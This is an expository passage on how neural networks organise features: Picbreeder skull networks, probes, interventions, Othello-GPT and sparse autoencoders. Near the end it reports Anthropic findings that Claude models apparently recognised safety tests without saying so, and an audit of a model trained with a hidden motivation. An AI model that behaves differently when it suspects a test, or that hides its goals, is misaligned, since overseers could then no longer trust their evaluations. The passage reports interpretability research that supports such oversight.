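A feature can be a direction across many units, so a network whose individual units look disorderly may still be well organised. To test this, Kumar and colleagues calculated the principal components of each layer in the trained network, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. These looked slightly more orderly than the network's individual units, but far less orderly than the evolved network's units. They also changed groups of weights in both networks in random directions. If the trained network were just a rotated version of the evolved one, these changes would have similar effects on both. Instead, they produced recognisable variations of the evolved network's output and meaningless distortions of the trained network's.

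This is good evidence against a simple rotation but weaker evidence against superposition. A layer never has more principal components than units, so the components can't separate features that outnumber the units.

Networks with only ReLU units also had FER, so the unusual mixture of activation functions doesn't explain the disorder either. Their hidden units showed skull shapes overlaid with fine patterns that cancelled out by the final layer.

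Three pictures are a small sample of the thousands on Picbreeder, but the earlier study by Huizinga and others found similar organisation in many Picbreeder networks, so the evolved skull is probably not a rare exception. A more serious limitation is that all three target pictures came from evolved networks. An orderly solution was therefore known to exist for each picture, and the pictures have regularities that this kind of network can easily produce. The results may not extend to photographs, which were not made by such networks.

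Picbreeder's users also influenced the outcome. People tend to like symmetry, and it appeared early in the skull's ancestry, between steps 20 and 36. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the picture looked like a skull only later. Users' choices may also have favoured networks whose pictures survived mutation, and varying a weight, as Kumar and colleagues did, is much like mutating it. The trained network's loss depended only on its finished picture, so training did not favour weights that people could change without spoiling the picture.

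The two networks share an architecture but also differ in how they can achieve symmetry. In the evolved network, a unit that computes $e^{-x^2}$ is symmetrical because it receives only the horizontal position $x$. In the fully connected network, the same unit also receives the vertical position $y$ and might compute $e^{-(x + 0.5y)^2}$. At $y = 0.4$, this gives 0.91 at $x = -0.5$ and 0.61 at $x = 0.5$. The evolved network gets exact symmetry from a missing connection, while the trained network would have to reduce the unwanted weight to zero or cancel its effect elsewhere.

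Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original sparse wiring three times, starting from different random weights each time, but every attempt got stuck and failed to draw the skull. They therefore had to train a network with many more connections than the evolved one. The extra connections let gradient descent reproduce the picture, but they also allowed many more disorderly ways of doing so.

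### The target or the mutations?

The contrast might come from evolution's random mutations or from Picbreeder's lack of a fixed target. *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) offers a way to separate the two. Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to search for existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and the search failed. They argue that the evolutionary algorithm can't be to blame, because NEAT had produced those images before.

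According to Kumar and colleagues, the networks from these targeted searches had many more units and connections than the Picbreeder originals.

| Method | Fixed picture as the target | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT | Bloated networks | Orderly networks on Picbreeder |
| Gradient descent | FER | No established method |

This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between mutation and gradients. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that evolutionary searches with a fixed target probably produce FER too, and that using gradient descent differently might avoid it.

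The control is limited because a bloated network isn't necessarily fractured, since its extra units might do nothing. Replacing Picbreeder's users with a target also removes several things at once, including their taste for symmetry, their freedom to change direction and their preference for networks with promising offspring. Earle and colleagues' AI agents evolved a fairly orderly skull, so human choosers may not be essential.

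Kumar and colleagues' main explanation is the order of learning. A network that learns symmetry first can reuse it in everything it learns later, while one that learns both halves of a skull at once would have to merge them afterward. One could test this by using gradient descent to train a single network on the images that evolved into the skull, in order, from the first symmetrical blob to the finished picture. If the order of learning is the main cause, this network's hidden units should be more organized than those of a network trained on the skull alone.

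### Wiring and depth

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the target fixed and changed the architecture. They started with the converted Picbreeder network and kept its wiring by preserving every weight that was exactly 0 or 1. They gave the other weights new random values and trained them with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetrical, so wiring explains part of the difference, but the result was fragile and never matched the evolved network.

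They also looked for good wiring without copying it from evolution. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts with a trained, fully connected network.

1. For each pair of units in a layer, compare their activations over the whole picture, $\mathbf{f}_k$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$, using cosine similarity:

$$S_{kj} = \frac{\mathbf{f}_k \cdot \mathbf{f}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_k \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{f}_j \rVert}$$

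2. Pair each unit with the one most similar to it. If their similarity exceeds a threshold, remove one of the two at random.
3. Train the remaining weights further, then repeat.

The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active units in the layer. With 20 active units, the threshold is only 0.05, so the method removes much more than near-duplicates. The method cut the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry.

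To measure the improvement, Do and colleagues added 0.5 to each nonzero weight in turn and had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, compare the new picture with the original. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{comp}}}{N_{\neq 0}}$$

where $N_{\neq 0}$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N_{\text{comp}}$ is the number that pass the test. In a network with 343 weights, a score of 0.18 would mean that about 62 passed.

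| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Similarity-based pruning, weakest optimiser | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, best optimiser | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apparently the original evolved networks | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The standard methods left similar numbers of weights, so sparsity alone doesn't produce the effect. Scores rose when a better optimiser fitted the picture more closely. Even so, the best pruned networks scored well below what appear to be the evolved networks' scores.

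It is unclear what the score measures. Do and colleagues describe a weight as passing if the changed picture still shows the same object. But they instructed the vision-language model to judge whether the picture has changed meaningfully, such as by losing a part. A weight that does nothing would pass the first test and fail the second. The fixed change of 0.5 is also proportionally larger for a small weight than for a large one, so the score depends partly on the scale of a network's weights. The pictures of hidden units support the ranking, but small differences in score mean little.

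The results also depended on depth. The skull network did best with 12 layers, and its orderly features disappeared with 11 or 13. The best depth was different for other pictures. More detailed images, measured by how poorly they compress as PNG files, tended to need more layers, although the relationship was noisy.

The mathematical explanation from Do and colleagues is that orderly solutions make up a shrinking share of all low-loss solutions as a network grows beyond the size it needs. Their argument is partly inconsistent. They say that nearly every low-loss solution should be orderly at the best size, but their formula gives a share of only 0.26% for a task with three parts. Their simulations do support the general trend, with orderly solutions becoming less common as networks get wider.

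### Training for regular activations

Pruning tidies a network that has already learned its task. Sheppard and colleagues instead changed the loss during training. They added a second network, a unified factored organizer (UFO), which tries to compress the first network's activations and reconstruct them. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the first network can lower its loss by making its activations more regular. The combined loss is

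$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{Kn} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{r}_k - r_k \rVert^2$$

In one version, $r_k$ lists the activations of hidden unit $k$ over all $n$ inputs, $\hat{r}_k$ is the organizer's reconstruction, and $K$ is the number of units. For a butterfly picture, the organizer had to compress each unit's 65,536 activations into two numbers, though it was also given labels for the unit's layer and activation function. Sheppard and colleagues first rescaled each unit's activations to the same mean and variance so that the network could not reduce the penalty by making all its activations tiny. They also started with $\lambda = 0$ and raised it gradually so that the network could begin learning the picture first.

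The organizer learns too. If it trained on all the activations, it would adapt to the irregular ones, and training would no longer push the first network to change them. Sheppard and colleagues therefore trained it on only some of them. In the butterfly experiment, they used the 25% of each unit's activations that the organizer already reconstructed best. The other activations still counted in the first network's loss.

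In successful runs, many hidden units became symmetrical or showed the butterfly's main shape. This weakens the idea that gradient descent towards a fixed target must produce disorder. But the result depended on the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The version that compressed each unit separately also produced many redundant units. By Kumar and colleagues' definition, a network with several copies of a regular pattern isn't unified, so regular activations alone aren't enough for UFR.

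Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether regularity helps learning, using their transformer for division modulo 97. They counted the steps it took to reach 99% accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Median steps without organizer | Median steps with organizer | Speed-up | Runs that succeeded with organizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 | 8,000 | 12 times | 8 of 8 |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 | 11,000 | 114 times | 6 of 8 |

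The larger ratio mostly reflects a much slower baseline. Both ratios come from the fastest version, which made attention weights regular instead of hidden units' activations. With weight decay, the versions that acted on hidden units were two to three times faster than the baseline. These figures count training steps, but each step takes more computation with an organizer.

The controls suggest that selective updating contributed. With weight decay, an otherwise identical organizer that learned from all the attention weights took 38,000 steps. But in another version, an organizer with fixed random weights reduced the time to 33,000 steps, while a selective one reduced it to 13,000. Some of the benefit may come from forcing activity through a bottleneck, even if the organizer has learned nothing about regularity. Modular division also has an unusually regular solution, so the speed-up may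 be smaller on tasks with less regular solutions.

### Do large models have FER?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also have FER, and argue that it would make them worse at generalising, creating and continuing to learn. Most of their evidence comes from older models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Its image generator drew a man's hand with an extra thumb but couldn't do the same for an ape. They interpret these failures as signs that each model had the relevant skill but could apply it only to particular subjects.

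Other explanations are possible. For example, replacing words in a sentence conflicts with keeping it grammatical, a conflict that doesn't arise with a list of numbers. Kumar and colleagues also treat Claude's use of a rough estimate when adding 36 and 59 as a sign of FER. But splitting addition into an estimate and an exact last digit could be sensible factoring if the model used the same two parts for every sum.

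GPT-4 no longer made GPT-3's mistake about the animals. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have unified its ways of counting, or that more training data may have covered the gap. Behaviour is therefore a poor test of their hypothesis. They treat failures as a sign of FER, but correct answers don't rule it out, because the trained skull network has FER and still produces a perfect picture.

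The evidence on newer models is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which OpenAI's GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. They also cite studies that found regular, curved arrangements of activations for counting, colours and days of the week. Sensitivity to wording could have causes other than FER, and a regular arrangement for counting doesn't show that a model uses the same arrangement whenever it counts, which a unified representation requires.

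Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may be closer to UFR on topics with plenty of training data. Kumar and colleagues had also wondered whether a network that learned many skulls would eventually store their symmetry once. When Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, butterfly and apple together, it remained disorderly even after pruning. This is a weak test, because three different objects have much less in common than many skulls would.

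In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Stanley says he would bet that large language models have fractured entangled representations (FER), but that researchers need more evidence. Some critics had told him that the apparent mess might be a good form of organisation that people don't yet understand. He finds this implausible because modularity is useful in so many fields, including engineering and biology. His reply is stronger for the skull network, where changing a weight reveals the interference, than for language models, where superposition can make single units look entangled with little harm to performance.

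A direct test would require looking inside the model. Researchers could find the internal state that a model uses to count chickens, change that state, and see whether the model's count of pencils also changes. If only the chicken count changed, this would suggest that counting is fractured. Changes in the model's answers about unrelated matters would suggest entanglement.

### Organisation and content

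Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved network "does know" that its skull is symmetric, by which they mean that it stores the pattern once and uses it for both halves. Their experiments support this claim about how the network is organised.

A network's organisation can affect what its states represent. Suppose an early unit's activation depends only on distance from the picture's midline, and later units use it to colour both sides. On Shea's theory, that unit could represent distance from the midline, because its dependence on that distance helps explain how the network produces the picture. A fractured network might contain no state with that role, even if it produced the same picture.

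It is harder to say that any unit represents a mouth, because only people's choices connect either network with mouths. The evolved network had no fixed target, so there was no correct place for it to put the mouth. The trained network, though disorderly, had a clearer standard of correctness because any difference from its target counted as an error. But that standard applied to the colours of pixels, not to mouths.

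A feature's content can be just as uncertain even if the feature is perfectly orderly. Suppose someone rebuilt the wolf classifier so that one unit detected pale ground and affected only the answer "Wolf". The unit would store one regularity in one place, without interfering with anything else. But its organisation wouldn't determine whether, in response to a husky in the snow, it wrongly represented a wolf or correctly represented snow.

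## How to test whether a feature drives behaviour

The rebuilt wolf unit would affect the answer because someone had connected it that way. With most features, researchers have to test whether later layers use them. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes an experiment on a network's activations for each of three conditions that many philosophers place on representation.

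### Three conditions and their tests

Harding's conditions for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. They apply to a pattern that includes the activations for every input in the task, because the activations for one input are informative only if other inputs produce different ones.

| Condition | Experiment | Result that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe to read the property off the activations | The probe does well on new inputs |
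| Use | Remove the information about the property and leave the rest alone | The output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | Take an input the network gets wrong and change the activations to fit the property's true value | The output improves in the expected way |

For example, suppose the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. If it doesn't, something else caused the mistake.

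A test of whether a feature drives behaviour should check that removing the feature changes the output in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. Removing the information that the subject is singular should make the two about equally likely. If the model instead chose "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, its output might be worse, but it would still be using the information about number.

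Real experiments can only approximate these. Nobody knows exactly how later layers detect a property, so Harding requires the removal to reduce how well every plausible probe can detect it, while barely affecting probes for other properties. In practice, researchers can train several probes, check a chosen list of other properties, and compare the removal's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

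Some philosophers would drop the third condition. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to include both. Yetman also objects that Harding's account makes representation relative to a task. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes similar tests for beliefs, finds the third condition redundant for its purposes.

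The third test can trace a mistake to a feature without settling what the feature represents. In the wolf classifier, the unit fires for a husky in the snow, and switching it off would correct the answer. This fits the view that the unit wrongly represented a wolf as present. But the unit also fires for a husky on pale ground without snow, and switching it off there would correct the answer too, which fits the view that it wrongly represented snow as present. Harding leaves the question of what the feature represents partly open by letting the researcher choose the task.

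### Usable and used

Baker and colleagues separate several things people can mean by calling a representation useful. The information it carries may be relevant to a goal, that information may be in a format that later parts of the system could read, or those parts may actually read it. The retina's output contains the information needed to identify an object, but not in a form that a simple decoder can use. A rat's brain might represent the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, although texture doesn't help the rat find its way.

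When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, several parts of its brain may carry information about direction, but perhaps only some of them affect the judgment. Neuroscientists link one part, area MT, to the judgment because altering its activity changes the monkey's decisions.

Baker and colleagues also describe misuse, in which a system has information but uses it wrongly. A person wearing prism glasses reaches to one side of an object, although the visual system still preserves most of the information about where it is. The error is in how that information guides the hand. A probe could miss this error because it measures whether information is usable. An intervention is needed to test whether and how the system uses it.

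### Why a good probe is weak evidence

A probe is also trained, so it may learn an ability that the network lacks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using ELMo's activations. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 7 and "ran" always tag 31, and trained probes to predict those. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could predict them correctly only by memorising each word's tag.

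| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted the real tags about equally well, but the large one could memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing accuracy on real and random tags can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and random tags was larger for the second layer (31.4 percentage points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify.

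*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives each word the same random tag everywhere, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Memorising each word's tag is therefore the best possible way to predict the random tags, which makes them a poor imitation of a real linguistic task.

Even a probe that has memorised nothing may read something other than the intended property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. And a probe that reads the right property still doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a 2021 test of this by Elazar and colleagues, who found the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, removed them from the activations, and measured how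 much the model's performance changed. Removing an easily read property did not always matter to performance.

### Removing, adding and swapping

An intervention changes a network's internal state while the input stays the same. Researchers first predict how the output should change if the feature does what they think it does. They then run the network up to the layer with the feature, alter the activations there, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the prediction.

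Researchers can remove a feature by setting it to zero or to its average value, add it by shifting the activations along its direction, or replace its value with the one it has on another input.

The two units from the wheel example can show how a swap works. A minus B was 2 if a photograph contained a wheel and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the next layer has a "car" unit that computes A − B − 1 and a brightness unit that computes A + B. A photograph of a car gives activations of 3 and 1, and one of an empty field gives 5 and 5. To move the car's wheel value into the field's activations without changing anything else, we change them only along the wheel direction, $d = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$:

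$$h' = h_{\text{field}} + \left(h_{\text{car}} \cdot d - h_{\text{field}} \cdot d\right) d = (5, 5) + \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1, -1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (6, 4)$$

If the network uses the wheel feature to recognise cars, the car score should rise to 1 and the brightness should stay the same.

| Activations | A | B | Car score | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Field | 5 | 5 | −1 | 10 |
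| Field with the car's wheel feature | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Field with the car's value for unit A | 3 | 5 | −3 | 8 |

Both predictions are right. Swapping unit A alone lowers the car score and changes the brightness, so a researcher who tested only single units could miss the feature.

Now suppose the next layer has only the brightness unit. A probe could still read the wheel feature perfectly, but swapping that feature would leave the output at 10 because the network doesn't use it.

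Removing a feature can make it seem less or more important than it is. If another group of units carries the same information, removing one copy may have no effect even though the network normally uses it. Removal can also harm the output only because it produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Swapping in the feature's value from another input makes this less likely, since the network does produce that value, but the combination of values may still be unusual.

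Causal abstraction extends swapping to whole algorithms. Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by computing $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, $S$ is 3 and the answer is 6. Another input starts with 4 and 5, so its $S$ is 9. Using that $S$ in the first calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researchers make the same swap in the network, using the feature they matched with $S$, and check whether the network also outputs 12. They repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network and the algorithm agree.

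### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied probes and interventions to a small transformer called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers gave the network only lists of moves, such as "E3, D6", with no rules or picture of the board, and trained it to predict a legal next move.

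The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, and only 0.01% of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% in another run where the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error in any layer.

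| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" gives an error of about 50%. Probes did better than that even on the random network, because random weights still pass on some information about which moves have occurred. So the evidence that training produced a representation of the board is the drop in probe error from 25.4% on the random network to 1.7% on the trained one. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe might itself have worked out the board, so it is unclear whether the network had.

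To test whether the network used a board, Li and colleagues edited its activations.

1. Take an unfinished game and choose one square to change, for example E6 from white to black.
2. Work out which moves would be legal on the changed board.
3. Starting at a middle layer, adjust the activations until the probe reads the changed board.
4. Repeat the adjustment in every later layer, because the network's own computation partly restores the original board.
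5. If the changed board has $N$ legal moves, compare them with the network's top $N$ predictions. Count every illegal move among the predictions and every legal move missing from them as an error.

Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the network's average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, they reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially strong evidence, because the network can't have learned the right moves for those boards from examples.

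In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the edits much simpler by relabelling the discs "mine" and "yours", which lets a linear probe read the board. To change a disc's owner, they added that square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02. A fixed direction can't work out the board from the moves, so these results make it much less likely that the probe was doing so instead of the model.

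A linear probe's accuracy can still look more impressive than it is, because remembering who played on each square is enough to get many squares right. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probe with a baseline board on which discs never change colour. The probe was 99% accurate and recovered 92% of the accuracy that knowing the colour changes could add to that baseline.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules. The probe directions for two versions were only moderately similar, yet edits made with one version's directions worked about as well on the other's boards. Comparing directions alone would have underestimated how much the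 networks' representations of the two versions had in common.

Othello-GPT doesn't rely entirely on a complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the right moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the right board, and this became more common towards the end. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to use simpler clues. Edits to its representation of the board late in the game left an average of only 0.112 errors, so it still uses the board then.

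The edits also produce something close to misrepresentation, because the altered features don't match the real game and the network predicts moves that would be legal if those features were accurate. For Harding's third test, researchers would instead start with the rare positions where the network predicts an illegal move, look for squares that its features get wrong, and check whether correcting them makes the prediction legal.

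### Many local rules

The edits show that the network uses features of the board, but not how it computes them. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report, suggests that the network combines many rules, each covering a few squares. For example, if the last move was A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong because B4 or C4 may belong to the other player, and later layers then correct the result.

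This may be partly because a transformer can't keep a board and update it after each move, as a person can. It can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers for the next, so it has to work out each position within a fixed number of layers, using at most partly finished results from earlier moves.

Local rules also help choose the moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make a particular move legal. The report found units in three of the later layers that detect 75.2% of these arrangements almost perfectly, each favouring a single move. Removing one of these units from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but changed the probability of other squares by only 0.03 points. In the final layer, removing such units raised the probability of their moves by 15 points, so those units make their moves less likely.

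In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each unit to predict its activation from a short series of questions about the board. In layer 5, simple trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 units well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such units with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units.

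Another experiment tested whether particular units served particular rules. It removed the units that responded to one arrangement and measured the effect in positions where that arrangement alone made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different arrangement made the move legal. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the units were specific to their rules. But in more than 90% of cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

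It is still unclear how far local rules explain the network. The interim report could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* disproved one theory of how the network computes which discs change colour. The paper presents this as mild evidence against the idea that single units carry out interpretable rules, though it tested only a narrow set of rules.

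The board features can represent the board even if the network computes them with a collection of imperfect local rules. Harding's conditions concern what information the features carry and how the network uses them, and features produced by such rules can meet both. The local-rules account matters more for predicting mistakes, because a network that combines local rules may fail in rare positions that a program following the rules of Othello would handle correctly.

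### Tests that are too easy to pass

Researchers often look for features without deciding in advance which ones they want. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few of them. Researchers, or another language model, then inspect the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and describe what those inputs have in common.

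In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. They found features that looked interpretable and often had automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers. A high score therefore can't show that training produced a feature, let alone that the network uses it.

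The result is less surprising given how well probes did on the random Othello network. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a dictionary can easily contain a direction for one particular word. The scores mostly measure whether a short description predicts when a feature is active, and "the word 'bank'" predicts this very well for such a direction. The result leaves open whether trained networks also contain features that affect their behaviour. To test this, researchers can run the same method on a random network for comparison, then remove the trained network's features to see whether it loses an ability that the random network never had.

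Intervention tests can also be too easy to pass. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, causal abstraction can match any network to any algorithm if it allows any mapping, however complicated, between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for deciding which of two people a sentence refers to, with perfect agreement, although the models couldn't do the task.

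An unrestricted mapping can do this because it can itself carry out the algorithm. If each input produces distinct activations, the mapping can identify the input from them, calculate what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with large probes.

The usual reply is to restrict the mapping. Harding suggests that a probe should generally be treated as a substitute for the later layers only if it is linear and no larger than necessary, though there may be exceptions. The Othello edits satisfy this restriction because they add a fixed direction for each square and layer. But a restriction can cause researchers to miss real features. The linear probes for black and white performed poorly, although the network held the information in another form, and some language models represent the days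 of the week as a circle, which doesn't lie along a single direction.

Researchers can also choose the mapping on one set of inputs and test it on others, or check whether the same kind of mapping succeeds on a network with random weights. Both checks still require an assumption about how networks store information, but they make that assumption easier to test, because a mapping that works equally well on random weights can't be evidence of what training produced.

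### Evidence from larger models

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears in larger language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 Google model, to predict whether a statement is true. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

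Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the changes didn't come from general damage. Over five repetitions with different samples, the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the average gap was smaller than the 27% result implies.

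Removing the shared features made the model answer "False" more often but didn't make it honest. In a check on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, as expected if the features supplied evidence for answering "True". The experiment covers only one probe on one fairly old model. It shows that this probe's direction mixed features the model relied on with others that mattered much less.

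A model can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour, and the size of this gap varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether linear methods could find the broader category a concept belongs to, and whether changing that category information changed the model's words. Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both tests. In Qwen3 14B, linear methods could often find the category, but changing it had only a weak effect on the model's words.

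Newer methods translate activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses three copies of a language model. The first is the model under study, the second turns an activation from the first into a written explanation, and the third estimates that activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the estimate is close to the original activation.

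Anthropic used the method to look for signs that Claude models recognised safety tests. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the explanations suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations. This suggests that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use.

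Accurate reconstruction is evidence that the text contains information about the activation, but some statements in the text may still be false, and the model may not use what the text describes. Anthropic reports that explanations sometimes contain made-up details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Its researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with independent methods.

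One check used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor using natural language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors using other interpretability tools did so in less than 3%. This supports using the autoencoders' explanations as a source of clues, though the auditor still failed in most attempts.

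Because the third copy of the model turns text into activations, researchers can also use it to intervene directly. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude is completing a couplet and, according to the explanation, already plans to end the line with "rabbit". To test this, a researcher could replace "rabbit" with "habit" in the explanation, rebuild an activation from each version, and add the difference between them to Claude's own activation. If the line then ended with "habit", that would be good evidence that Claude uses the planned word. The same approach could test whether recognising a safety test changes Claude's behaviour.

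### Use in designed, evolved and trained networks

Only design can guarantee that a network uses a feature, and only if the designer also controls the components that read it. In Tracr's program for counting x's, the attention layer computes the fraction of x's from `is_x` alone. For the input "x a c", changing `is_x` from 0 to 1 at "c" must therefore raise the output there from 1/3 to 2/3, so this intervention checks that the compiler worked.

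Specifying what a feature represents does not guarantee that it affects the network's output. Suppose a bird classifier has a layer of concept units, but also a side connection that carries other activations straight to the final layer. Training might put all the weight on the side connection. The "red wing" unit would then match its label on every photograph, and a probe would decode it perfectly, but switching it on or off would never change the predicted species. Without the side connection, the classifier has to use the concept units, although it may be relying on information in their activations other than the concepts, a problem called leakage.

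In an evolutionary search, selection guarantees only that the whole network did well enough to be copied. The Markov brain with a perfect score at catching blocks had four units that did nothing. Its task has only 80 starting conditions, so a researcher could find every unit that matters on its own by running all 80 with each unit held at 0 and then at 1. Holding pairs of units fixed would reveal some that back each other up. A mutation that raised a network's score must have affected its behaviour when it arose, but a later mutation may have made the resulting feature redundant.

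Gradient descent also makes a feature likely to be used, but for a different reason. Without a special loss term, the error can shape a hidden unit only through the unit's effect on the output. If training has given a unit a new and specific response, the unit almost certainly affected the output at some point. But this argument applies to units, and a probe can read any direction across many units. In the version of the wheel example with only a brightness unit, training could adjust both A and B because their sum matters. Their difference would be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. On a theory that says representation requires a consumer, that difference represents nothing, even if a probe could use it to find every wheel.

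## What the features of language models are about

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active whenever a text discusses grapefruit, and that removing this feature stops the model from writing sensibly about grapefruit. The model clearly uses the feature, but the feature could be about the fruit, or about the word "grapefruit" and the words that tend to appear near it. A model trained only on text has never encountered one without the other, much as the wolf classifier's 20 training photographs never showed a wolf without snow. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) raises this question about grapefruits and governments. The feature might also represent what people believe about grapefruit, or it might represent nothing.

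### Symbols, vectors and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar problem for programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would find only more unknown symbols in each definition. Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning without someone to interpret them, and called this the symbol grounding problem.

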